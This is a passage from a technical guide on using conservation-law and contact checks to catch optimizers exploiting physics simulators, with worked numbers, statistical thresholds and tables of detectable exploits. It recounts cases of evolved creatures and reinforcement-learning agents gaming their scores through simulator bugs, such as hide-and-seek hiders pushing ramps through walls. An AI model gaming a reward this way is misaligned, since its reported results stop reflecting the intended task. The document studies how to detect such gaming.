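### How the time step sets the floor

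*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, by Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, measures how much a high drift floor can hide. It uses the Acrobot benchmark, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint. Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments, distributes Acrobot with a time step of 0.2 seconds and a fourth-order Runge-Kutta integrator. This integrator evaluates the forces four times per step and is far more accurate than Euler's method at small steps.

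The simulated pendulum had a wrong link mass or link length, but its energy was computed with the correct values. This mismatch makes the computed energy vary during the motion, so an energy check should reveal it. The table shows the smallest error that the check could trace to the energy balance.

| Time step | Relative energy drift with correct values | Smallest mass or length error found |
|---|---|---|
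| 0.2 s (as distributed) | 3.55 × 10⁻³ | none, even at 30% |
| 0.05 s | 4.19 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% or less |
| 0.01 s | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.1% or less |

At the distributed time step, ordinary drift violated energy conservation more than a 30 percent error in a link's mass did. A 1 percent length error changed the pendulum's angular velocity by 1.6 rad/s, which is easy to see when comparing two runs, but the energy check did not flag it. Cutting the time step to a quarter of its original size reduced the drift by a factor of about 850 and let the energy check detect errors of 0.1 percent.

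These drift values depend on the motion being simulated. In a 40-second run without motor torque, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael measured a drift of 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ at the same 0.2-second step, less than a fifth of the value in the table. A floor measured on one set of motions could easily be wrong by a factor of five for another.

Loosening the tolerance until ordinary drift passes is not a good solution either. The paper also reports a search of the recorded motion for a formula whose value stays constant, which should be the energy. At 0.2 seconds, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ rejected the energy because it drifted too much. A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ accepted one formula, but 62 percent of it had nothing to do with energy. At 0.01 seconds, the 10⁻⁶ tolerance correctly identified the energy.

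The residual used to judge a score has to come from the run that produced the score. Optimizing at a coarse time step and replaying only the winning actions at a fine one takes less computing time than optimizing at the fine step. The replay is a useful test, but it is a different trajectory. If the exploit depends on the coarse step, it may vanish in the replay, and the replay's balance will then close.

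### Floors in current and older engines

Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues (2022), in *Dojo*, repeated the closed-system test on a free-floating humanoid they called the astronaut, simulated without gravity, contacts, joint damping or joint limits. It started at rest, and random motor torques moved its joints for one second. Its total linear and angular momentum should have stayed at zero. They then let it drift for 100 seconds and tracked its energy, using time steps from 0.001 to 0.1 seconds.

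MuJoCo drifted in all the tests. Dojo conserved linear and angular momentum to machine precision. Its energy oscillated within narrow bounds, and smaller time steps reduced the oscillations. Dojo uses a variational integrator, which derives its update rule from a discrete version of the principle of least action and therefore conserves momentum. The comparison is four years old and comes from Dojo's developers, so it is not a guide to how much MuJoCo drifts today.

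*GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that compares simulators with motion-capture recordings of real objects. It tested Isaac Sim 6.0.0, Genesis 1.12.0 and Newton 1.3.0 with measured physical parameters and otherwise default settings. None was accurate on every task, and the largest errors came from sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and deforming soft bodies. These errors are not drift floors, because they can come from a wrong model of the material as well as from numerical drift. However, one of the tests does measure a drift floor, by recording the share of initial energy that an undamped pendulum loses. An engineer can repeat this test in any simulator.

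The momentum residual also has a minimum size that depends on the solver. Position-based dynamics moves bodies directly to positions that satisfy the constraints, then computes their velocities. *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) reports that the standard version, which builds rigid bodies out of particles, does not conserve momentum. Small "ghost forces" accumulate over time, and the drift grows with the number of particles.

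But *Survey of Rigid Body Simulation with Extended Position Based Dynamics* (Seabra, Lopes and Pereira, 2023) found that a later variant for rigid bodies came closest to theory on a Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball knocks out the ball at the far end. PhysX and Havok, two common game engines, wrongly set the middle balls moving. The two papers tested different variants on different tasks, so you can infer little about a method's floor from its name.

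Reducing the time step may not reduce the residual at contacts. Howell and colleagues dropped a model of the Atlas humanoid onto a flat surface in MuJoCo. Its feet sank 28 mm into the surface with a step of 0.01 seconds and 46 mm with a step of 0.001 seconds. MuJoCo uses soft contacts, which let bodies overlap, and a smaller step does not make them harder. A rule against any overlap would fail every landing in such a model, so the non-penetration check needs a stated depth limit taken from reference landings.

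### Putting residuals on a common scale

A residual of 5.9 J is large for a hopper but negligible for a truck. Dividing the residual by a typical energy makes it comparable across machines, but the choice of energy can determine whether a trajectory passes. For the hopper's jump, 5.9 J is 10 percent of the 58.9 J gained, 9.5 percent of the 62 J its motors supplied, and 4.5 percent of the sum of all the entries in the balance (62 J of work, 9 J of losses and 58.9 J gained). With a 5 percent limit, the jump fails by the first two measures and passes by the third.

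The initial energy is a particularly poor number to divide the residual by when gravity is involved, because the zero point of potential energy is arbitrary. If the engineer measures height from the crouch, the hopper starts with no energy and the percentage is infinite. Initial momentum has a similar problem, because the astronaut starts with none. More stable divisors are the work supplied for energy and, under gravity, the total weight times the elapsed time for momentum. The audit must use the same divisor for the reference trajectories.

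Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael divide each residual by the sum of the absolute values of the formula's terms. For a link of length ℓ, where x² + y² − ℓ² should be zero, the divisor is x² + y² + ℓ². This works well unless the formula has only one term. In the Reacher arm benchmark, the fingertip should stay in the same plane as the target, so its vertical offset should be zero. The divisor is then the size of the offset itself, and the ratio is 1 whether the offset is 10⁻³ or 10⁻³⁰. They therefore also require the residual to reach a minimum size in the formula's original units.

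The period over which the engineer adds up the residual matters as much as the divisor. Suppose ordinary error adds a random amount to each step, with a standard deviation of 0.01 J. Random errors partly cancel, so the total over 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 0.3 J. An exploit that creates 0.002 J per step is too small to detect in any single step, but it adds up to 2 J, more than six times the standard deviation of the total. A glitch that creates 0.1 J once is ten standard deviations in its own step but only about a third of one in the total. A good audit therefore checks single steps, the whole run, and a few window lengths in between, which also limits how long an earlier loss can mask a later gain.

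### Percentages, multiples and statistical tests

A fixed percentage is the easiest limit to state and to compare across projects. *PhysCodeBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that asks language models to write simulations from a description, uses 5 percent. Its checks read the state directly from the physics engine. In collisions, total momentum may change by at most 5 percent of its initial value. In free fall, the fitted acceleration must be within 5 percent of g, or between about 9.3 and 10.3 m/s². The same tolerance applies to the kinetic energy that remains after a collision.

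For soft bodies and fluids, where energy can dissipate in many ways, Xie and colleagues check that energy only decreases, that the scene settles, and that bodies do not pass through each other. These checks replace the percentage threshold.

These checks are meant to separate programs that simulate the wrong physics from programs that fail to run. The likely physics mistakes are large, such as a wrong value of gravity, and a 5 percent limit is tight enough to catch many of them. An optimizer is a different problem because it can exploit any surplus the limit allows. For the hopper, 5 percent of the supplied work is 3.1 J, enough for about 3 cm of extra height, and a search that includes the check could learn to use all of it.

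The engineering-simulation manual mentioned earlier gives a typical energy error of less than 1 percent. That figure describes healthy runs of one program, with all the artificial contact and constraint work included in the energy balance. It does not automatically apply to another simulator. On Acrobot with a 0.01-second step, a 1 percent limit would allow energy drift more than half a million times the normal amount.

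Setting the limit at a multiple of the floor accounts for the simulator but not for the spread of ordinary residuals, which can be much larger than their average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the engineer has run the hopper through many ordinary jumps and found residuals with a mean of 0.2 J and a standard deviation of 1.1 J. A limit of ten times the mean would be 2 J, and about 5 percent of ordinary jumps would exceed it if the residuals follow a normal distribution. A limit of ten times the standard deviation would be 11 J, which is too high to catch the 5.9 J surplus.

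A statistical test uses the whole distribution of reference residuals. The simplest test ranks the new run's residual among them. If the new run is ordinary and comparable to 99 reference runs, it has a 1 percent chance of having the largest residual of the hundred. The test requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent takes 999 reference runs.

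A rank test ignores the size of the residuals, so it can indicate a broken law when the differences are negligible. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael compared two batches of 32 residuals and found that the test could give a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹² when the residuals differed only in the seventeenth significant digit. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing is wrong.) They therefore skip the test unless at least one residual exceeds 10⁻⁸. They based this limit on the precision of the recordings, because many of the environments store observations as 32-bit numbers, which alone causes errors of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. The timing mismatch in Reacher's observations, at 6 × 10⁻⁹, falls below the limit, and they found it by other means.

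An audit report should give both the test result and the size of the residual, in joules or newton-seconds, because a smaller p-value does not mean a larger violation. In one set of tests, a 30 percent error in a link's mass and a 0.1 percent error in gravity produced the same p-value. Every faulty residual exceeded every reference residual in both cases, which gave the lowest p-value the test could produce. The ratio of the faulty residual to the reference residual was about 2 billion for the mass error and 12 million for the gravity error.

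### Several checks and dependent measurements

An audit usually includes many checks, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm. One energy balance, three components of linear momentum, three of angular momentum and three contact rules make ten checks. If each has a 1 percent false-alarm rate and they are independent, about 9.6 percent of ordinary runs will fail at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the false-alarm rate permitted for the whole audit by the number of checks. Allowing each of the ten checks 0.1 percent keeps the total at or below 1 percent, even if the checks are not independent. With normally distributed residuals, this moves the limit for each check from 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations. If the audit also examines separate time windows, every window counts as another check.

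Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael apply the correction across the relations they test on one system, but not across the different faults they study, because an engineer auditing one simulator wants to control the false-alarm rate for that simulator. By the same reasoning, a team that audits every checkpoint of a training run and reacts to any alarm should also correct across checkpoints.

Four short blocks cut from one long run may provide little more reference information than a single block, because they share a starting state, and therefore an energy level and a rate of drift.

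Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael measured the effect by comparing a correct simulator with itself 500 times for each setting, changing only the random seed, so any alarm was false. The intended false alarm rate was 1 percent. Each side of a comparison had eight runs, and the block version of the test split each run into four pieces. On Acrobot, without the 10⁻⁸ limit, the block test raised false alarms in 10.2 percent of comparisons. With measurement noise added, the rate was 2.6 percent, with or without the limit. When the test treated each whole run as a single measurement, the highest false alarm rate was 1.4 percent, with a confidence interval of 0.7 to 2.9 percent, which includes the intended 1 percent.

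A rough calculation gives a rate close to the 10.2 percent. If the four blocks of each run were completely dependent, the test would have a quarter of the data it assumes and would underestimate the random variation by a factor of two. Acrobot has three relations to check, so the Bonferroni correction allows each a false-alarm rate of 0.33 percent, which puts the limit at 2.7 standard deviations. The underestimate would reduce the real limit to 1.36 standard deviations, which an ordinary result exceeds about 9 percent of the time.

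Switching to whole runs didn't weaken the test, and with noisy data it detected slightly more of the planted faults. The two versions performed about equally well on Reacher, as expected, because its data came from independently drawn poses instead of continuous motion.

### Correcting for the optimizer's choice

The hopper's residual of 5.9 J is (5.9 − 0.2) / 1.1 = 5.2 standard deviations above the mean of the reference jumps. If residuals were normally distributed, a jump picked at random would have about a one in ten million chance of a residual this large. That probability doesn't apply here because the optimizer tried many jumps and kept the highest, and a positive residual makes a jump higher.

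In the extreme case where the score depends only on the residual, an optimizer that tries 1,000 jumps containing only ordinary error and keeps the best will keep the one with the largest residual. The largest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, or 3.8 J for the hopper. A common rule of thumb, which treats anything beyond three standard deviations as suspicious, would raise a false alarm in 74 percent of these searches.

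To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole search at 1 percent, the engineer divides 1 percent by the number of candidates and uses the result as the false-alarm rate for each candidate, as in the correction for several checks.

| Candidates tried | Average residual of the winner | Limit for 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 J | 2.8 J |
| 1,000 | 3.8 J | 4.9 J |
| 100,000 | 5.0 J | 5.9 J |
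| 1,000,000 | 5.5 J | 6.4 J |

A residual of 5.9 J is well over the limit after a search of 1,000 candidates and right at the limit after 100,000. After a million, it would no longer be evidence of anything beyond ordinary error. The count has to include every jump the optimizer scored, even those it discarded early. Many of the scored jumps are near-copies of one another, so the full count sets the limit somewhat higher than necessary.

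The score depends on technique as well as on the residual, so the correction can be smaller. Each joule of surplus lifts the 10 kg hopper by about 1 cm, so ordinary residuals vary the jump height by about 1.1 cm. Early in the search, differences in technique might vary it by 10 cm. The best of 1,000 jumps then wins mostly because of its technique, and its residual averages only about 0.6 J. Late in the search, the candidates are nearly identical. If technique varies the height by just 0.5 cm, the best jump usually wins because of its residual, which averages about 3.5 J. An engineer can estimate the size of this effect from the correlation between residual and score among the reference runs, provided those runs are about as similar to each other as the final candidates are.

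The limits in the table also depend on the residuals being normally distributed far into the tail, where there are hardly any reference runs to confirm it. Contact errors often include rare large values. If the hopper's residuals had the same mean and standard deviation but followed Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, about one ordinary jump in 1,800 would exceed 5.9 J. The best of 1,000 would then exceed it in roughly 40 percent of searches. A few hundred reference jumps can't reliably distinguish the two distributions.

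New runs avoid most of this difficulty. The engineer replays the winning jump 20 times with tiny changes to the starting crouch and computes the residual of each replay. The optimizer did not choose these replays, so the limit for a single run applies again. Their average is more precise, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 J. If the 5.9 J came from ordinary errors that happened to add up, the replays should scatter around 0.2 J. If the average stays near 5.9 J, the motion itself reliably triggers an error.

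A low average is harder to interpret, because some exploits need exact timing and would fail if the crouch changed slightly. In both cases, the original jump reached its recorded height with energy the motors did not supply, so the engineer should deduct about 6 cm from its score.

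## Which exploits leave a violation and which leave none

A check can detect an exploit only if the exploit changes the quantity the check measures. If a ramp slides through a wall at constant speed, its energy and momentum don't change, so it passes both balance checks even though the motion is impossible.

The table shows which common exploits leave a violation under each check. The first five columns belong to a self-audit and the last to a specification audit. "Yes" means the exploit leaves a violation, although a small one may fall below the drift floor.

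| Exploit | Energy | Linear momentum | Angular momentum | Mass | Non-penetration | Specification limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator adds energy | yes | sometimes | sometimes | no | no | sometimes |
| Two parts push each other apart too hard | yes | no | no | no | sometimes | sometimes |
| Force missing from the log | if it does work | yes | sometimes | no | no | sometimes |
| Logged force with no reaction on another body | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
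| Missing gyroscopic term | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Negative tank volume reset to zero | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | yes | no | sometimes |
| Body passes through a wall | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Motor stronger than the real one | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Wrong mass | no | no | no | no | no | usually |
| Wrong friction coefficient | no | no | no | no | no | sometimes |
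| Missing drag, wear or flexing | no | no | no | no | no | if the engineer adds the effect |
| Score rewards the wrong behaviour | no | no | no | no | no | no |

### Faults that upset only some balances

Sims's twitching swimmers gained energy from the integrator. A joint pushes on two parts with equal and opposite forces. If the integrator tracks each part's velocity separately, the parts gain equal and opposite momentum, so total linear momentum stays correct while the energy grows. Angular momentum can drift, because the parts have moved by the end of the step and the two forces no longer lie on the line between them. If the integrator works with joint angles instead, both linear and angular momentum may drift.

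A collision error can also push two parts apart with equal and opposite forces. Lehman and colleagues describe creatures that jumped by knocking the corners of two of their own body parts together, which triggered an error that threw them into the air. If the error forces were equal and opposite, only the energy balance would fail, and the creature's centre of mass could rise only if some part of it also pushed on the ground. If the forces didn't cancel, the creature also gained upward momentum that no external force supplied. Lehman and colleagues don't say which happened.

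A force missing from the log always causes a violation of the linear momentum balance, but it doesn't violate the energy balance if it acts sideways, bending a robot's path without changing its speed. When the log includes the force but no other body receives the reaction, as in box surfing, all the simulator's own balances still hold.

The tank model's guard creates water, so the mass balance fails. A model that tracks only volumes has no energy or momentum to check. In a model that tracked those too, the new water would add potential energy if it appeared at a height, and momentum if it was already moving.

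### A spinning body with a missing term

A satellite tumbling in space, with no outside torque, must keep the same angular momentum in both size and direction. Its spin can still change. Euler's equations describe how, using three axes fixed to the body:

I₁·ω̇₁ = (I₂ − I₃)·ω₂·ω₃

I₂·ω̇₂ = (I₃ − I₁)·ω₃·ω₁

I₃·ω̇₃ = (I₁ − I₂)·ω₁·ω₂

Here I₁, I₂ and I₃ are the body's inertias about the three axes, ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ are the components of its spin, and a dot means rate of change. The right-hand sides are the gyroscopic term. A programmer may leave this term out to keep fast-spinning bodies from diverging, and the simulated spin then never changes.

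Suppose the inertias are (1, 2, 3) kg·m² and the spin is (1, 0, 1) rad/s. The second equation says that a real body would start to spin about its middle axis, with ω₂ growing at (3 − 1)·1·1/2 = 1 rad/s². In the faulty simulator ω₂ stays at zero. The energy is

½(1·1² + 2·0² + 3·1²) = 2 J

and it never changes. The angular momentum, measured along the body's axes, is (1·1, 2·0, 3·1) = (1, 0, 3). Its size is √10, or about 3.16 kg·m²/s, and that never changes either.

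But the body's axes are turning, and they carry the angular momentum with them. Seen from outside, it changes at the rate

ω × L = (1, 0, 1) × (1, 0, 3) = (0, −2, 0)

The fictitious torque of 2 N·m is perpendicular to the spin, so it does no work. It is also perpendicular to the angular momentum, so it changes that vector's direction but not its magnitude. An audit that tracks only energy and the magnitude of the angular momentum would never detect it.

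Checking the balance of all three components along axes fixed in space catches the fault. The angular momentum vector sweeps around a cone at about 27 degrees to the spin axis, completing a circuit every 4.4 seconds. After 2.2 seconds the residual is 2.8 kg·m²/s, nearly as large as the angular momentum itself. After 4.4 seconds it is back to zero, so an audit of a 4.4-second run would miss the fault if it compared only the start and end, but would find it if it used shorter windows.

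The faulty body satisfies all three relations that *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* lists for a free rigid body, so they would not catch the fault. One requires the squares of the four numbers that store the body's orientation to add up to 1. The other two are the sums of Iω² and of I²ω² over the three axes, which equal twice the energy and the squared magnitude of the angular momentum. The paper ran no experiments on this system, so the gap did not affect its results.

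A similar omission in the two-link Acrobot does break the energy balance. Without the Coriolis terms, which also depend on velocity, its equations do not conserve energy, whatever masses are chosen. The Acrobot's mass matrix M changes with posture, so even without motors or damping, its energy changes at the rate ½q̇ᵀṀq̇ unless the Coriolis terms cancel it. A single rigid body has constant inertia about its own axes, so omitting its velocity-dependent term does not affect energy conservation.

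### Walls, gaps and impossible positions

Suppose a 10 kg ramp slides at 2 m/s through a wall that exerts no force on it. The ramp has 20 J of kinetic energy and 20 N·s of momentum before, during and after the crossing. Neither formula includes the wall's position. The error appears only in the gap φ between the ramp and the wall, which becomes negative.

The hiders in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment had a strong reason to remove the ramps, which seekers used to climb into their shelters. Baker and colleagues report that hiders learned to build shelters after about 25 million games, and that seekers learned to use the ramps after another 75 million. Dharna and colleagues quote a statement in which OpenAI says only that the hiders exploited MuJoCo's handling of contacts to get rid of the ramps. Dharna and colleagues added the explanation that the ramp went through the wall.

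Neither account gives the ramp's speed or the forces on it. It probably did not cross at constant velocity, because the hiders were pushing it and MuJoCo's soft walls push back when something sinks into them. If the log contained those forces, the momentum balance could close. The energy balance could close too, unless the contact returned more energy than it had absorbed, so only the negative gap is certain.

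Contact errors can also let one body push on another across a gap. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) mentions that MuJoCo's softened contacts can let objects glide at a distance from each other. The floor then supports a body without touching it. The balances still hold because the force is upward and equal to the body's weight. The contact rule N·φ = 0 fails because the pressing force N and the gap φ are both positive.

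The friction rule also covers a wall-climbing exploit that Lehman and colleagues describe. Robots in the video game NERO evolved a wiggle that let them walk up vertical walls because of a bug in the game engine. Friction can hold a robot on a wall only if something presses it against the wall. Once the robot has left the floor, nothing does, so N is zero and the friction limit μN is also zero. An energy check might pass the climb if the log recorded enough motor work to lift the robot.

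The computer scientist William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists' formula for the forces between atoms gave this arrangement a very low energy, and recomputing the energy with the same formula would have given the same value. Checking for a minimum distance between atoms would have rejected the arrangement. The physicists patched the formula, and the next search found low-energy results that violated a different physical law.

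### A braking force recorded as zero

Feldt's aircraft-braking programs scored perfectly because an overflow sometimes turned a huge force into zero. According to Lehman and colleagues, the aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the program controls the pressure on the drums. They do not say whether the simulator also used the zero to compute the aircraft's motion. Which checks would have worked depends on whether it did.

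A hypothetical 10,000 kg aircraft landing at 60 m/s has 600,000 N·s of momentum and 18 million joules of kinetic energy. If the simulator slows the aircraft with the original force but sends a force of zero to the scoring code, the aircraft stops with no recorded force to account for it. The momentum residual is −600,000 N·s and the energy residual is −18 million joules. A check that looks only for unexplained energy gains would not flag this loss.

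If the simulator used the zero force to move the aircraft, the aircraft kept its speed during those steps and both balances close. The fault would then show up as an aircraft that failed to slow down. The account describes the solutions as braking very efficiently, which favours the first possibility but does not prove it, because the force was zero only some of the time.

A limit on the commanded pressure would have caught the programs in either case. Stopping from 60 m/s within 100 m takes an average force of 180,000 N, and a real brake can't exert enormously more force than its job requires. An engineer should apply such limits to the command itself, before any calculation that might corrupt it.

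### Why a motion can pass every check and still be wrong

Conservation laws and contact rules are necessary conditions. Every possible motion satisfies them, but so do many impossible ones.

Three equal steel balls hang in a row, as in a short Newton's cradle, and the first swings into the other two at 1 m/s. In reality the first ball almost stops and the third flies off at almost 1 m/s. Suppose a simulator instead sends the first ball backward at 1/3 m/s and the other two forward together at 2/3 m/s. For balls of 1 kg, the momentum afterwards is

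−1/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 1 kg·m/s

and twice the kinetic energy is

1/9 + 4/9 + 4/9 = 1 J

Total momentum and kinetic energy both match their values before the collision, and no ball passes through another. The contact impulses are 4/3 N·s between the first two balls and 2/3 N·s between the last two. Both are pushes, and each ball's change in velocity agrees with the impulses on it. A simulator that resolves both contacts simultaneously, with perfectly elastic bounces, produces exactly this result. The real outcome differs because of how the shock travels through the row, which none of the checks measures.

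A humanoid with 20 joints has 26 accelerations at any instant, 20 for the joints and six for the trunk. The balances for energy, linear momentum and angular momentum give only seven equations, so the accelerations could be wrong in 19 independent ways and still satisfy all seven equations. For example, the simulator could give one arm too much acceleration and offset it with errors elsewhere in the body.

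An engineer can close much of this gap with inverse dynamics, which uses the recorded acceleration to compute the torque each joint would have needed. Comparing those torques with the logged ones gives an equation for every joint. The method still takes the contact forces from the log, and the three-ball example shows that wrong contact forces can be consistent with every acceleration.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael prove a general result about the states near the correct next state that satisfy every invariant on the list. If these states form a set with more dimensions than the set of states the system can reach in one step, some of them are unreachable, even arbitrarily close to the correct state. A model can predict one of these unreachable states with a residual of exactly zero.

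They also test for this by counting the independent invariants at sampled states. The Acrobot's observation has six numbers, and three independent invariants apply to them when the motor is off: a unit-length rule for each of the two angles, and the energy. That leaves three dimensions, the same number as the set of states with a given energy. Without the energy rule, four dimensions remain and the list of invariants is too weak. But this test covers only which states are allowed, not the order in which the run visits them. An unpowered Acrobot follows a single curve through the three-dimensional set from a given start, yet a recording that jumped between unrelated states of equal energy would also satisfy all three invariants.

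Process engineers know the linear version of this problem from gross-error detection, the search for faulty flow meters and leaks in a plant. Suppose pipe 1 splits into pipes 2 and 3, which rejoin as pipe 4. The true flows F satisfy

F₁ − F₂ − F₃ = 0

F₂ + F₃ − F₄ = 0

In matrix form, the balances are A·F = 0, where F is the vector of true flows. If the meters have errors e, they read F + e, and the residuals are A·(F + e) = A·e, so they depend only on the errors. The balances cannot detect an error in the null space of A, where A·e = 0.

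Suppose pipe 1 splits into pipes 2 and 3, which rejoin as pipe 4, and the true flows are 10, 6, 4 and 10 m³ per hour. If the meter in pipe 2 wrongly reads 7, the balances at the two junctions have residuals of −1 and +1. If the meter in pipe 3 also reads 3 instead of 4, both residuals are zero. Readings of 11, 7, 4 and 11 pass as well, although three of the four meters are wrong. With four meters and only two independent balances, two independent patterns of error go undetected. Repeating the measurements does not reveal these errors, however precise the measurements are. The engineer needs another equation, such as a heat balance if the pipes have different temperatures, or a second meter on one of the pipes.

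The balances of a moving robot are not linear, but they are approximately linear for small errors, with the derivatives of each balance with respect to each recorded quantity taking the place of the matrix A. Each independent check added removes one pattern of error that would otherwise leave no violation.

High detection rates in published tests do not show how often real faults leave no violation. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael planted 15 faults, each chosen in advance to break a known invariant, and found all of them when there was no measurement noise. This is a sensible way to test whether a method identifies the right invariant, but it excludes faults that break none. The method also raises no alarms when its automatic search finds no invariants. The search correctly found none on Hopper and HalfCheetah, two standard running tasks with motors, damping and ground contact, so the lack of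 an alarm on these tasks does not show that a trajectory is free of faults.

### Physics the simulator leaves out

An exploit that relies on the simulator leaving out some physics leaves no residual, because the balance leaves out the same physics. The simulator is internally consistent, but its model differs from the real system.

An electric motor in a robot, for example, usually spins many times faster than the joint it drives. The gearing multiplies the rotor's inertia at the joint by the square of the gear ratio, so a rotor of 0.0001 kg·m² behind a 50:1 gearbox adds 0.25 kg·m² there. If the leg itself also has 0.25 kg·m², a simulator that omits the rotor's inertia lets the leg accelerate twice as fast as it should.

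A torque of 10 N·m on the simulated leg gives an acceleration of 40 rad/s². After 0.1 seconds the leg has turned 0.2 radians and is rotating at 4 rad/s. The motor has done 10 × 0.2 = 2 J of work, and the leg has ½ × 0.25 × 4² = 2 J of kinetic energy, so the residual is zero. A specification audit that includes the rotor would count another 2 J of kinetic energy, giving a 2 J surplus.

Bullet, a widely used simulator, did not natively support this inertia. Acosta and colleagues therefore left Bullet out of their tests on the two-legged robot Cassie, because the inertia matters a great deal in Cassie's legs.

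Similarly, a simulator without air has no entry for drag in its energy balance. A running robot with a frontal area of about 0.5 m² meets roughly 30 N of drag at 10 m/s and needs about 300 W to push through it. The engineer can add this 300 W to a specification audit, but only after thinking of drag. Motor strength and overheating need limits instead of extra entries. A motor that safely delivers 300 W for one second may burn out after a minute, so the limits should cover average power over long periods as well as peak power.

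Flexing can make a forward-kinematics check misleading. A robot arm 0.8 m long that holds a 5 kg weight has a torque of about 39 N·m on its shoulder. If the shoulder's gearbox has a stiffness of 2,000 N·m per radian, the hand sags by 1.6 cm. A recording of the real arm would therefore fail the check, while a rigid simulator passes because it puts the hand exactly at the position calculated from the joint angles.

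Wear builds up over thousands of runs, so it does not appear in the recording of a single one. An optimizer may choose a gait that slams a gearbox against its stop at every stride, and the simulated motion will not change even after ten thousand impacts.

### Wrong masses and friction coefficients

A simulator with the wrong parameters also produces consistent physics. Suppose the hypothetical hopper has a mass of 10 kg, but the simulator uses 8 kg. A 0.60 m jump raises the simulated hopper's potential energy by 47.1 J. If its motors did exactly that much work after losses, the self-audit balances. A specification audit using the true mass requires 58.9 J and gives a residual of +11.8 J. Weighing the robot would reveal this error, but the mass of each link also matters and is harder to measure once the robot is assembled.

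The independent values have to be fairly accurate. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael deliberately shifted the coefficients in their reference formulas. Their test found between 9 and 13 of the 15 planted faults with shifts of about 1 percent, but only 4 to 8 with shifts of about 10 percent. None of the shifts they tested caused a false alarm.

Successful training is not evidence that the simulator's mass is right. In another of the paper's experiments, a learning program received an extra reward for bringing the Acrobot's energy close to a target, using an energy formula recovered from a simulator with a wrong mass. Errors of 10, 30 and even 100 percent barely changed how quickly the program learned. An error of 300 percent slowed it down, but it still learned faster than without the extra reward. The paper notes that such an error causes problems later, when the policy controls hardware with the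 correct mass.

Friction is harder to determine than mass because it belongs to a pair of surfaces and varies with dust and wear, so a specification audit may not have a reliable value to use. Acosta and colleagues compared three simulators with 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They measured the friction coefficient by tilting the surface until the cube slid. They then adjusted friction, stiffness and damping in each simulator to match the recorded tosses as closely as possible. The last column shows the result of applying the ordinary friction formula to each coefficient, for a block that starts at 3 m/s.

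| | Friction coefficient | Average position error, % of cube width | Sliding distance from 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt measurement | 0.18 | – | 2.5 m |
| Drake | 0.10 | 13.5 | 4.6 m |
| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 25.1 | 2.1 m |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 14.9 | 1.3 m |

The sliding distances differ by a factor of more than three, but each slide satisfies the energy and momentum balances. In each, the block loses all its kinetic energy to friction, and the friction impulse equals the momentum it loses.

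A specification audit that allows friction up to 0.18 times the pressing force would pass Drake's cube and fail Bullet's, even though Bullet reproduced the real tosses almost as well. A stricter rule, requiring the friction on a sliding body to equal 0.18 times the pressing force, would fail all three simulators. Acosta and colleagues suggest that the fitted values compensate for effects that the contact models leave out. So exceeding the friction limit is weaker evidence of an exploit than exceeding a motor's power limit. If the engineer widens the friction limit to allow every value in the table, a wrong coefficient can pass both audits.

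### When the physics is right and the score is wrong

Some exploits involve no physical error. Before the twitching swimmers, Sims had tried to evolve creatures that moved across land. Lehman and colleagues report that he scored them by their average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel farther.

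A creature 2 m tall, with its weight spread evenly, has its centre of mass 1 m above the ground. Falling flat releases about 9.8 J per kilogram, enough for a speed of 4.4 m/s if all of it became forward motion. The energy balance includes this potential energy from the start, its conversion to motion and its loss on landing. The ground supplies the horizontal push. All of this is physically possible, and a real tower would fall the same way.

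The energy ledger is still useful here because it shows that the motors did almost no work. A high score with so little actuator work should make an engineer look for another source of energy, which in this case was the creature's starting position. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its movement. Running the simulation for longer would also have helped, since a creature that can fall only once gains nothing from extra time.

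In a later experiment on a different simulation platform, Peter Krcah scored creatures on how high they jumped. Some grew into tall towers and scored well without moving. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and somersaulted as it fell, swinging the lowest block high into the air. This scored nearly ten times better than earlier jumps.

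An environment can also lack a boundary that its designers took for granted. Dharna and colleagues report that the first version of the hide-and-seek world had no edge. The hiders grabbed a movable wall and ran away from the seekers indefinitely, holding it behind them as a screen. The designers added walls around the play area, and OpenAI also penalized agents that strayed too far outside it. A physics check would find no violation in this exploit, since a person could do the same on a large enough field.

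### Tests for the exploits that pass

Each class that the balances miss needs a different test.

| What is wrong | Test that could find it |
|---|---|
| Motors are too strong or never overheat | Force, speed and power limits applied to the recorded run |
| A mass is wrong | Independent weighing, then a specification audit |
| Friction or stiffness is wrong | Repeated runs with varied parameters |
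| Drag or rotor inertia is missing | Runs with the effect added, or a hardware trial |
| Parts flex or wear out | Hardware trials, with long ones for wear |
| A contact gives the wrong bounce | Comparison with recorded impacts |
| The score rewards the wrong behaviour | A longer run, a different start, and a look at the motion |

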